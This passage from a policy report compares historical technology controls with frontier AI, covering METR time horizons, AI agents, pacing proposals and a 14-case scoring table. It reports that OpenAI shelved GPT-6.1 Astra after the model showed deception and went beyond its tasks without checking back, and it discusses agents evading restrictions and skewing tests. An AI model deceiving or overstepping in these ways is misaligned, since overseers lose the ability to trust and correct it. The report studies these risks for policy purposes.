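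### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. For each task, it estimates how long a human expert would need. It then fits a curve that can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is *h*, since the chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*.

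METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a time horizon measures task difficulty and that agents usually finish much faster than people, so a model with a 40-hour horizon does not necessarily work alone for 40 hours. For control, the horizon is a rough guide to how much work a person could hand over without reviewing the steps.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added longer tasks for the update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year.

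The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions. But a plausible error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Most of the human times for the newest tasks are estimates.

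Measured performance is also much lower on real work. When OpenAI's staff delegate research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents finish 46 percent of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. Faisal reports the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Real assignments are often vague and depend on things only colleagues know. Models also did badly on METR's new tests of judgement. METR asked them to design evaluations for its own research and judged none of the results good enough to use.

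Models can therefore work alone for longest on tasks with a checkable answer, which still include a good deal of programming and hacking. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People at the company still choose the priorities and decide whether to deploy a model.

### Agents with access to people's accounts

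Ordinary users now delegate work to AI agents too. In January 2025, OpenAI released an agent that could operate a web browser, and several companies have since offered personal agents that can send email or make purchases through a user's accounts. In early 2026, many people also began using OpenClaw, a free agent program that runs on their own computers. A company that hosts an agent can suspend it for everyone, but nobody can do this with a program that runs on thousands of separate machines. The company that supplies the underlying model can still cut off access, unless the user runs an open-weight model.

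An agent also makes it harder to assign responsibility. The court in Morris's case could rely on his intention to enter other people's computers. Someone who asks an agent to find a cheap flight may not intend or foresee that it will break into a computer. Legislators could still make the user or the developer liable, as a dog's owner can be liable for a bite, but they would have to decide which of the two could better prevent the harm.

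On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). The company had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so the independence that was part of its appeal was also part of the problem.

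The decision fits the older cases, in which control worked best before release. But OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results and made the decision itself, and a competitor with the same results might have gone ahead. The model was also already running inside the company, where an agent with access to code and computers could do damage without a public release.

### When the controlled object can pursue goals

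The older technologies, such as plutonium and mines, did not change in response to inspections or barriers. An AI agent can change its plan when it meets an obstacle, and if it is pursuing a goal its operators did not intend, it may try to get round their restrictions. A deceptive model can also make test results misleading, so an inspector would have to consider whether the model was behaving normally as well as whether its owner was telling the truth. Punishment deters people who fear losing money or freedom, but nobody knows how to deter a model in the same way.

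Developers can train an AI agent to refuse a harmful request, ask permission before an important step, and stop when told to, whereas no one can tell a buried mine to spare a child or to stop working when a war ends. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that such training does not always work, but each improvement in it would give people a means of control that they never had over mines, worms or viruses.

In late 2026, frontier AI is highly autonomous on well-defined computer work and much less autonomous on work that needs judgement. A developer can reverse a release only while the model stays on the developer's servers.

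## How much the technology is worth and whether there is a substitute

A developer that can still withdraw a model may not want to, because the model earns too much money. This suggests a simpler explanation for much of the history of control: whether people give up a technology may depend on whether they can do without it, rather than on what it costs or how fast it spreads. If so, a technology's value could explain some failures of control that seem to be caused by its other properties. For instance, anyone could copy encryption software, but the American government relaxed its controls only once banks and shops needed it.

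### Military value against horror

Scharre and Lamberth apply this explanation to weapons. In their model, governments want to control a weapon when its horribleness outweighs its military value. Horribleness includes needless injury, harm to civilians and danger to political stability. Practical conditions, such as a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, then determine whether the control can work.

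In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre consider military value the most important factor, and they illustrate this by comparing nuclear with chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, yet most nuclear powers have renounced chemical weapons and kept their nuclear ones. However, this comparison only concerns possession. Despite their military value, nuclear weapons also have one of the longest records of restraint in use, as no state has used one in war since 1945.

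Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at control. They count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used, even if some states cheated. They judge that 29 succeeded at least partly, six failed, three were short-lived and three worked for a time but later collapsed. The results of the other three are unknown. The table sorts these verdicts by kind of rule.

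| Kind of rule | Attempts | At least partly successful | Short-lived or collapsed | Failed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using a weapon | 15 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rule allowing some uses of a weapon but not others | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Limit on making, owning, deploying or exporting | 25 | 19 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The success rate is probably too high. Three of the successes kept weapons off the Moon, the seabed and Antarctica, where few governments had much reason to put them. Scharre and Lamberth also set no common period for judging success, and they judged the cases in 2022, before New START expired and five countries left the mine ban.

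More importantly, the list has no ratings for military value or horror, so it cannot test the model's main claim. It better supports the claim about clear lines, because every rule that took effect and failed outright left some use of the weapon legal. Even the two failed bans in the first row had gaps, since the popes banned the crossbow only against Christians and the 1899 declaration banned gas only in projectiles. The failure in the last row, a proposed ban on submarines, never took effect.

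But value may explain this pattern too. States that badly want a weapon will refuse a complete ban and accept only a partial rule. In 1921–22, for example, Britain proposed abolishing submarines, but France and others refused, so the conference settled for rules on their use. We cannot separate the effect of an unclear line from that of a valuable weapon using the table alone, but individual cases can help us do so.

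### Crossbows, submarines and bombers

Pope Urban II banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097, and Innocent II repeated the ban in 1139. By the end of the twelfth century the weapon was in widespread use. Scharre and Lamberth doubt that the church objected to killing from a distance, since ordinary bows had a longer range. They find it more plausible that the ruling class feared a weapon with which a barely trained commoner could kill a knight. But the 1139 decree also condemned archers, which fits that theory less well. The crossbow's value was surely the main reason the ban failed, but the ban was also weak. A ruler could lawfully keep crossbows for wars against non-Christians, and he had no assurance that his enemies would obey the ban if he did.

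German submarine policy in the First World War changed with what Germany expected to gain. At first, submarine captains warned merchant crews and let them leave before sinking their ships. Britain then blockaded Germany, and in February 1915 Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone. Britain had already begun arming merchant ships, and told their captains they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In May a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, including 128 Americans. After American protests, Germany restricted its attacks for much of the next year and a half.

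In December 1916 the German naval staff calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would defeat Britain within five months. Germany had no substitute for the submarine, because the British navy kept the German surface fleet in port most of the time. Germany lifted its restrictions on submarine attacks early in 1917, and in April the United States declared war. The submarine had hardly changed since 1915, but the German government now thought that unrestricted attacks were worth a war with the United States.

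City bombing fits the value explanation less well, because restraint collapsed even though bombing achieved much less than its supporters had promised. When war began in 1939, President Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany still bombed Warsaw, claiming that it was a defended city. Hitler was more careful with Britain, which was much better able to retaliate than Poland. After Germany bombed Rotterdam in May 1940, British bombers began attacking industrial targets in Germany, but they aimed so badly that they often hit houses. On 24 August, German crews lost at night bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz.

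The expected value of bombing did play a part. Hugh Trenchard, who had led the Royal Air Force, claimed that bombing did twenty times as much damage to morale as to property, apparently without evidence. After France fell in June 1940, bombers were also almost the only way Britain could strike Germany itself. But Scharre and Lamberth find no evidence that either government's leaders expected bombing to bring a quick surrender. They blame accident, anger and a rule that a lost crew could break by mistake. All three probably mattered, and a rule that was easier for aircrews to keep might have lasted longer.

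### Gas and blinding lasers

The main powers in the Second World War had large stocks of gas and almost never used it against one another. In the First World War gas had killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead, and armies had since issued masks and prepared to retaliate. A simple inequality shows why they might hold back. Using gas is worthwhile only if

*g* > *rL* + *h*

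where *g* is the expected military gain, *r* the chance that the enemy replies in kind, *L* the damage from that reply, and *h* other costs, such as losing the support of neutral countries. Against an enemy with its own gas, *r* is close to 1, and masks also reduce *g*. Against people with neither gas nor masks, *r* is close to zero and *g* is large.

The exceptions fit this reasoning. Japan used gas against China, which had none. Germany never used it against the Allied armies but murdered people with it on a vast scale in its death camps. More recently, the Syrian government used gas against civilians. James Morrow, a political scientist whom Lamberth and Scharre cite, studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

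The threat of retaliation alone cannot explain why gas and bombing had different outcomes, because Britain and Germany could bomb each other too. "No gas" was a much clearer rule than any limit on bombing. Governments could also keep gas in central stores, where no junior officer could use it by mistake, whereas bomber crews regularly flew over enemy territory.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a weaker test of whether states will give up something useful. No army has fielded one, although Scharre and Lamberth think that such lasers would have military value and that many armies could build them. But an army that gives them up loses very little, because it can still shoot the same enemy soldiers or dazzle them temporarily.

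### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Scharre and Lamberth, relying on Noel Perrin's 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*, call Japan's abandonment of firearms one of the most successful weapons restrictions ever. Japanese armies used tens of thousands of guns in the 1590s. In 1607, after Tokugawa Ieyasu had united the country, his government ordered gunsmiths to move to one town. Two years later it began paying them salaries whether or not they made guns. By Perrin's account, production fell to a few hundred guns a year, and Japan had no modern artillery when an American fleet arrived in 1853.

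Historians of Japan have challenged much of this story. David Howell has shown that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them against animals that ate their crops. The authorities licensed and registered these guns but did not try to remove them all. Samurai also kept guns in castle armouries and went on studying gunnery. The government restricted production and Japanese gun design fell behind, but the country did not give up firearms.

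What remains of the story fits the explanation that a technology is easier to govern when it is worth less. No powerful neighbour threatened Japan, and it fought hardly any wars for more than two centuries, so its rulers had little to gain from better guns. Henry VIII of England tried to limit guns to the rich in 1523, then opened ownership to all males aged 16 or over when he went to war with France in 1543. Japan's government also changed its policy once it faced a foreign threat.

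### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were commercially valuable, and governments got rid of them anyway. They do not burn and are not very poisonous, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica thinned severely every spring.

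The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to freeze their CFC use at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 members agreed to end nearly all use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement, which gave those countries a reason to join.

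Countries have since phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the protocol controls. The concentration of the main CFCs in the air has been falling for decades. In 2022, the protocol's scientific advisers expected the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

CFCs were easier to control because few companies made them, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. Substitutes also helped, but many were not ready in 1987. Spray cans could use other gases, whereas refrigerators needed new chemicals. DuPont had largely stopped work on these in the early 1980s, and said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. The controls therefore helped create some of the substitutes that made it affordable to comply.

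Economists had also compared the Montreal Protocol's costs and benefits in advance. According to figures that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later compiled, the American government expected the protocol to cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancer. It expected to gain even if no other country cut CFCs. An estimate for the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases put the cost to the United States at $325 billion and the benefit at $12 billion. The United States ratified the Montreal Protocol but not the Kyoto Protocol. Both sets of figures are uncertain, and the Kyoto estimate probably understated the harm from climate change, but neither depended on knowing whether the controls succeeded.

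The same treaty covers methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone. Industrial countries were supposed to stop most uses by 2005, but members could ask for exemptions where farmers lacked a practical alternative. The United States obtained a large exemption that year, and Californian strawberry growers kept using the chemical under exemptions until 2016. Control was slower where the substitute was worse, even though many of the governments were the same.

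Some producers also cheated after substitutes became available, and in one case outsiders detected it by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had apparently used CFC-11 to make foam because it was cheap. Emissions fell again after the reports were published and the Chinese authorities acted.

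### Valuable technologies that people left alone

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which an actor could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. Such cases would show that large expected gains do not always lead people to pursue a technology.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three cases. The first is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that amount, but opposition from scientists and activists has blocked most experiments. The second is nuclear power, which many countries have restricted despite its benefits. The third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately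 infect volunteers. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one for a Covid vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

The estimates of total value overstate the temptation, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Cooling the planet would benefit billions of people, but a company that paid for it could not charge them. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. The relevant figure for predicting whether a control will hold is what the people who must obey it would gain by breaking it, which may be a small fraction of the total.

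Even so, a technology's value does not fully explain whether a country adopts it. France and Italy could both have benefited from nuclear power, but France built dozens of reactors while Italy closed its few. Public opinion and the rules that followed from it explain much of the difference. AI Impacts also notes that people blame a regulator who approves something dangerous, but rarely one who blocks something useful. A regulator can therefore refuse a technology worth billions to other people and face little blame.

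Human cloning, often cited as a success for restraint, was easier to give up. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, and in 2018 a Chinese team reported the first monkeys cloned by the same method. Many countries prohibit cloning a person, and nobody has shown that it has happened. But most attempts to clone an animal fail, some of the offspring are unhealthy, and infertile couples have safer options. Cloning embryos to obtain stem cells promised more medical value and caused a longer dispute. Interest declined after 2007, when researchers made similar cells from ordinary human skin, so a substitute again made restraint easier.

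### Does value explain too much?

After a control fails, a historian can always conclude that the technology was too valuable to give up. Budgets, war plans and cost estimates from before the outcome avoid this problem, but they give mixed results. The estimates for CFCs and greenhouse gases were correct in direction, as was the German calculation of 1916. But many delegates at the Hague in 1899 thought submarines would be useful only for defending coasts, so a scorer relying on their views would have underrated the weapon, and one relying on views from the 1930s would have overrated city bombing. Early estimates are therefore least reliable for new weapons, which is where governments most want to use such estimates.

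Control can also change a technology's value. AI Impacts argues that restrictions on nuclear power made reactors less competitive by slowing the learning that would have lowered their cost. If a scorer looks only at the later price, the technology seems to have been easy to give up all along.

Value is also probably not a property of the technology itself. Submarines were worth less to Britain, which had the largest surface fleet and depended on merchant ships, than to countries with weaker navies. Gas was more useful to Japan in China than to Germany against Britain, and mines became more attractive to Latvia when Russia became more threatening. The weapon was much the same in each case, so the difference in value came from who held it and who opposed them.

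A technology's value is still worth including, as long as each score is for a particular date and a particular group, which should be the people whose cooperation the control depends on. Whether a substitute exists is closer to a technical question, and people at the time can often answer it in advance. In most of these cases where restraint held, people could give up the technology and still get most of what they wanted from it.

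### The price of slowing AI

The commercial stakes in frontier AI are very large. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and describes its potential market as $30 trillion. This figure is a sales pitch rather than a revenue forecast, but it shows what investors hope for. Anthropic would also collect much of this money itself, unlike a company that paid to cool the planet. Armed forces see AI as valuable too. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to electricity or the combustion engine, and think that giving up all military AI would be like giving up industrialisation in the nineteenth century.

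No substitute would do everything that frontier AI is expected to do, but a narrower restriction may leave good substitutes. A company that has to delay its newest model can keep selling the previous one, which is usually only slightly worse. OpenAI, for example, gave up the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The loss from restraint therefore depends on how much of AI a rule covers and for how long.

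In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number of signatories later reached 1,386. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing that progress, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

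Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

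Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called this very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would give up half of it. One reader replied that the company was also sacrificing capabilities work by moving many researchers to safety.

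The expected effect on AI progress is much smaller than the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's decision would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) welcomed the essay but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so Lifland wants to pause now and then try to negotiate an international agreement.

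Amodei's proposed speed limit would do more. It would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment delayed it by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good. This close substitute makes the waiting period easier for companies to accept but less effective. These results and the AI Futures Project's own estimate come from the same group's modelling, so they are not independent evidence.

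Critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate and compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will go well if everyone does their job. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company that is winning. A leader can gain from a limit that preserves its lead, as Britain might have done if other countries had given up submarines. This is a reason to examine the terms closely, but a limit that suits the leader can still reduce the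 danger.

So far, AI companies have accepted delays of weeks at their own expense, but none has given up a capability that its competitors kept. Restraint in using poison gas lasted because each side could retaliate, and cutting CFCs benefited even a country that acted alone. An AI company that slows down by itself has neither advantage, although it may make its own models safer.

Partial control may also help less with AI than with ozone-depleting chemicals. The ozone layer can recover even if a few factories cheat, because the damage depends on the total amount of chemicals released. If a single AI system could cause a global disaster, as AI Impacts fears, a control that stopped 99 percent of dangerous projects could still fail to prevent one.

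## Fourteen cases scored on the same properties

The sections on single properties drew mostly on cases where each property seemed to matter, and almost any property can look important when cases are chosen that way. This section applies a stricter test by scoring all eight properties on the same 14 attempts at control, ten aimed at weapons and four at mainly civilian technologies. The scores are this report's own.

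### The scoring rules

Each case is one control with one aim and a fixed period. The scores describe the technology as it was when the control began. For every property, "high" means the form that is supposed to make control harder, and "medium" means anything between the high and low descriptions.

| Property | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to distinguish | Outsiders must go inside to tell forbidden from permitted activity, and the technology is in wide military or civilian use | Outsiders can tell from a distance |
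| Copyable | A holder can duplicate it as a file or text | Somebody has to manufacture each unit |
| Easy to learn | A person with ordinary technical training can make or run it from instructions | It takes an experienced team years |
| Getting cheaper | The cost of a given capability at least halved in the previous five years | The cost hardly changed |
| Widely held | Producers in more than 30 countries, or members of the public | Producers in five countries or fewer |
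| Changing fast | A technical rule from five years earlier would no longer fit | Such a rule would still fit |
| Autonomous | It acts or spreads with nobody directing it | A person directs each use |
| Valuable | The people who had to cooperate would lose a lot and had no close substitute | They would lose little, or had a close substitute |

"Widely held" stands in for diffusion speed because controls are often meant to prevent spread after the start date. For 11 of the 14 cases, the distinguishability scores follow from ratings that Vaynman and Volpe published, which leaves less room to adjust the scores to fit the outcome. The other scores are judgements by someone who knew how each case ended.

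A control "held" if it met its aim with limited exceptions. It "partly" held if it achieved much of its aim but a leading member broke it on a large scale, or several members left. Otherwise it failed.

Encryption shows how the scoring rules work. The control is the American limit on exporting strong encryption, dated from the 40-bit rule of 1992, and it failed. Banks, armies and criminals could all use the same program, so encryption scores high on being hard to distinguish. It was also easy to copy, and an ordinary computer user could run PGP, so it scores high on both of those properties. It gets two more high scores because the computers that ran it had become much cheaper and PGP was already in public hands. The main algorithms dated from the 1970s, but the machines for running and attacking them were improving quickly, so the rate of change is medium. Autonomy is low. Value is high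 because software companies wanted to sell strong encryption and a short key was a poor substitute for a long one.

### The scores

H, M and L stand for high, medium and low.

| Case | Period and aim | Hard to distinguish | Copyable | Easy to learn | Getting cheaper | Widely held | Changing fast | Autonomous | Valuable | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1970–2026, no new nuclear states | M | L | L | L | M | L | L | M | Held |
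| Chemical weapons | 1993–2026, no stocks or use | H | L | M | L | M | L | L | L | Held |
| Biological weapons | 1972–2026, no weapons programmes | H | M | L | L | L | M | H | L | Partly |
| Long-range missiles | 1972–2026, cap the two largest forces | L | L | L | L | L | M | L | M | Held |
| Anti-satellite weapons | 1978–89, agree on a ban | H | L | L | L | L | M | L | M | Failed |
| Armed drones | 2001–20, keep them to a few trusted states | L | L | M | M | L | M | L | M | Failed |
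| Submarines | 1936–45, no sinking of merchant ships without warning | L | L | L | L | M | L | L | H | Failed |
| Blinding lasers | 1995–2026, no use | L | L | M | M | L | M | L | L | Held |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1997–2026, no stocks or use by members | L | L | H | L | H | L | H | M | Partly |
| Encryption | 1992–2000, no strong products abroad | H | H | H | H | H | M | L | H | Failed |
| Fast computers | 1992–2006, deny them to countries of concern | H | L | M | H | M | H | L | H | Failed |
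| Recombinant DNA | 1976–82, contain risky experiments | M | M | M | M | M | H | H | M | Held |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 1987–2010, phase out most uses | M | L | M | L | M | L | L | M | Held |
| Cyber weapons | 2013–26, restrict sales of intrusion tools | H | H | M | M | H | H | M | H | Failed |

Some verdicts are debatable. The nuclear treaty counts as having held because, as Scharre and Lamberth note, only North Korea has ever withdrawn from it, though three other nuclear-armed states never joined. The biological convention is scored "partly" because of the Soviet programme, and the mine ban is scored the same because five states recently left it. Cyber weapons count as a failure because governments that could not write intrusion tools themselves kept buying them from private companies.

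### What the counts show

Six of the 14 controls failed. The table below compares the failure rates of high and low scorers on each property. Differences are in percentage points, and the last column shows the difference when the two partial results are counted as failures.

| Property | Failures among high scorers | Failures among low scorers | Difference | With partial results as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
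| Valuable | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 | +100 | +67 |
| Getting cheaper | 2 of 2 | 2 of 8 | +75 | +50 |
| Copyable | 2 of 2 | 4 of 10 | +60 | +50 |
| Changing fast | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 | +47 | +27 |
| Hard to distinguish | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 | +27 | +23 |
| Widely held | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 | +27 | +40 |
| Easy to learn | 1 of 2 | 2 of 5 | +10 | +40 |
| Autonomous | 0 of 3 | 5 of 10 | −50 | +17 |

Value separates the failures from the successes perfectly. If the six failures had fallen at random, a property with these scores would separate them this well about once in 143 tries, although testing eight properties makes a lucky match more likely. A bigger worry is that hindsight may have influenced the scores. A scorer could reasonably have rated the value of the bomb as high in 1970, and that of refrigerants as high in 1987, when their replacements were not ready. With those two changes, four of the six cases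 rated high on value fail, the difference drops to 67 points, and falling cost ranks first.

The results for copying and falling cost are each based on two high-scoring cases. Two cases drawn at random from the 14 would both be failures about one time in six.

Autonomy appears to help control only because of how the table counts partial results. Controls on biological weapons and mines, which are both autonomous, partly held, and counting them as failures changes the difference from −50 to +17. The table also leaves out the controls that autonomy damaged most, such as the 1907 rules on naval mines.

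The kind of control predicts the outcome almost as well as value does. The rules on drones, encryption, fast computers and intrusion tools were all export controls, and all four failed, compared with two of the other ten. Three of the four technologies that scored high on value are in that group. Part of the apparent effect of value could therefore come from the difficulty of restricting exports while other suppliers are free to sell.

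But export controls do not always fail. Scharre and Lamberth credit the main export regimes for missiles, conventional arms, and chemical and biological materials with at least some success. They argue that such regimes can at best slow the spread of a technology, and that they slow it more when outsiders find it harder to build the technology themselves or assemble it from commercial products. If the missile row used the 1987 export regime instead of the limits on the superpowers' own forces, the table would include an export control that partly worked.

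### When the measure of success changes

Vaynman and Volpe record whether states reached an agreement, while Scharre and Lamberth record whether states restrained themselves. The two measures give opposite results for submarines and anti-satellite weapons.

The London treaty of 1930 limited Britain, the United States and Japan to 52,700 tons of submarines each, and Cold War treaties limited submarines that carried long-range missiles. Vaynman and Volpe therefore list submarines among the technologies with agreements. Scharre and Lamberth list the rule on sinking merchant ships separately and record that compliance collapsed in war. Similarly, several treaties limited the number of aircraft, but the 1907 rule against bombing undefended towns failed.

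This report scores anti-satellite weapons as a failure because the stated aim of the talks was a ban, and Vaynman and Volpe record no agreement. Scharre and Lamberth, however, count the superpowers' restraint during the Cold War as a success.

Eight of the 14 cases appear in both datasets: nuclear, chemical, biological and anti-satellite weapons, long-range missiles, submarines, blinding lasers and mines. The next table shows the number of failures among those eight under each measure, using the property scores above.

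| Failure means | Hard to distinguish: high scorers | Hard to distinguish: low scorers | Valuable: high scorers | Valuable: low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Stated aim not met | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| No restraint | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |

Weapons that are hard to distinguish do worse when failure means having no agreement, but better when it means a lack of restraint. A weapon's value predicts nothing about agreements but something about restraint. Each of these results comes from a single case, either submarines or anti-satellite weapons, so they are weak evidence. Still, a plausible explanation is that governments consider whether they can check a promise before they sign it, but are most tempted to break it during a war. This would also explain why distinguishability seemed to have a strong effect in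 Vaynman and Volpe's data but seems to have only a modest one here.

### Cases that differ in one respect

In one of two closely matched pairs, long-range missiles and anti-satellite weapons have the same score on seven properties and differ only in distinguishability. The missile limits held, while the anti-satellite talks failed. The same two governments negotiated over both in the same years, so this comparison is unusually good evidence that distinguishability matters for reaching an agreement.

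Armed drones and blinding lasers also match on seven properties and differ only in value. The drone control failed and the laser ban held. That comparison is much weaker, because the drone control was a refusal to sell the technology, while the laser ban was a promise not to use it. Scores on a three-level scale can match even when the cases are very different.

The missile freeze proposed in 1964 and the limits agreed in 1972 allow a comparison within one technology. Between those dates, missiles became easier to tell from space rockets, and no other score on this scale clearly changed. But Vaynman and Volpe write in their online appendix that in 1964 the Soviet Union was behind in missiles and expected to catch up soon, so a freeze would have locked in its disadvantage. That obstacle was gone by 1972. The comparison supports distinguishability as an explanation for the different outcomes,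 but it cannot rule out the change in the balance of forces.

Iran may provide a further test. It launched a satellite from a mobile launcher in 2020 and later tested a solid-fuelled satellite rocket. Mobile launchers and solid fuel are more typical of missiles than of space rockets. If distinguishability matters, limits on Iranian missiles should become harder to negotiate as the country's missile and space programmes converge.

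The method of enriching uranium changed while the material and the general aim stayed the same. Only the five recognised nuclear powers built large gaseous diffusion plants, but more than a dozen countries developed centrifuges. The centrifuge lowered the cost of entry and made a plant much easier to hide, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered more. Vaynman and Volpe score nuclear technology from 1945 to 2020 as a single case, so their data do not reflect the change in method.

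The land-mine agreements are the hardest to explain with any theory based on technology. A mine would get the same eight scores in 1980 and 1997, yet the 1980 limits on its use failed and the 1997 ban mostly held among its members. The form of the rule may explain the difference, as may the choice of countries that joined. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that many countries joined after the Cold War because they were not using mines anyway. The countries that most wanted mines stayed out, so the ban's members were easier to hold to a rule than armies in general.

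### Properties that come together

Technologies that are easy to copy also tend to be cheap and to spread quickly, so we cannot tell from the scores which of these features makes them hard to control. If each technology is rated as either high or not high on ease of copying, falling cost and being widely held, there are eight possible combinations, but the 14 cases cover only five.

| Copyable | Getting cheaper | Widely held | Cases |
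|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Encryption |
| Yes | No | Yes | Cyber weapons |
| No | Yes | No | Fast computers |
| No | No | Yes | Anti-personnel mines |
| No | No | No | The other ten |

We can't separate the effect of easy copying from that of wide holding, because the table has no technology that anyone could copy but few people had. It also has no copyable technology that people could easily do without, since encryption and cyber weapons both score high on value. The published hydrogen bomb designs come close, but the main obstacle to making a hydrogen bomb is getting the physical material.

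Statistical methods cannot fill this gap. Eight properties at three levels allow 6,561 combinations, so a regression on 14 cases would have to extrapolate to nearly all of them. With so few cases, it could also fit the outcomes closely even if the scores were random. Fourteen cases are far too few even to test a single property. If 60 percent of high-scoring cases and 30 percent of low-scoring cases failed, a study would need about 40 of each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

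### Dropping or redating one case

Removing any single case leaves value ranked first and autonomy last, but the order in between can change. Without mines, ease of learning moves from seventh place to a tie for third, and its difference rises from 10 points to 60. Without encryption, that difference falls to −40 points. Without recombinant DNA, which changed fast and stayed under control, rate of advance moves from fourth place to second.

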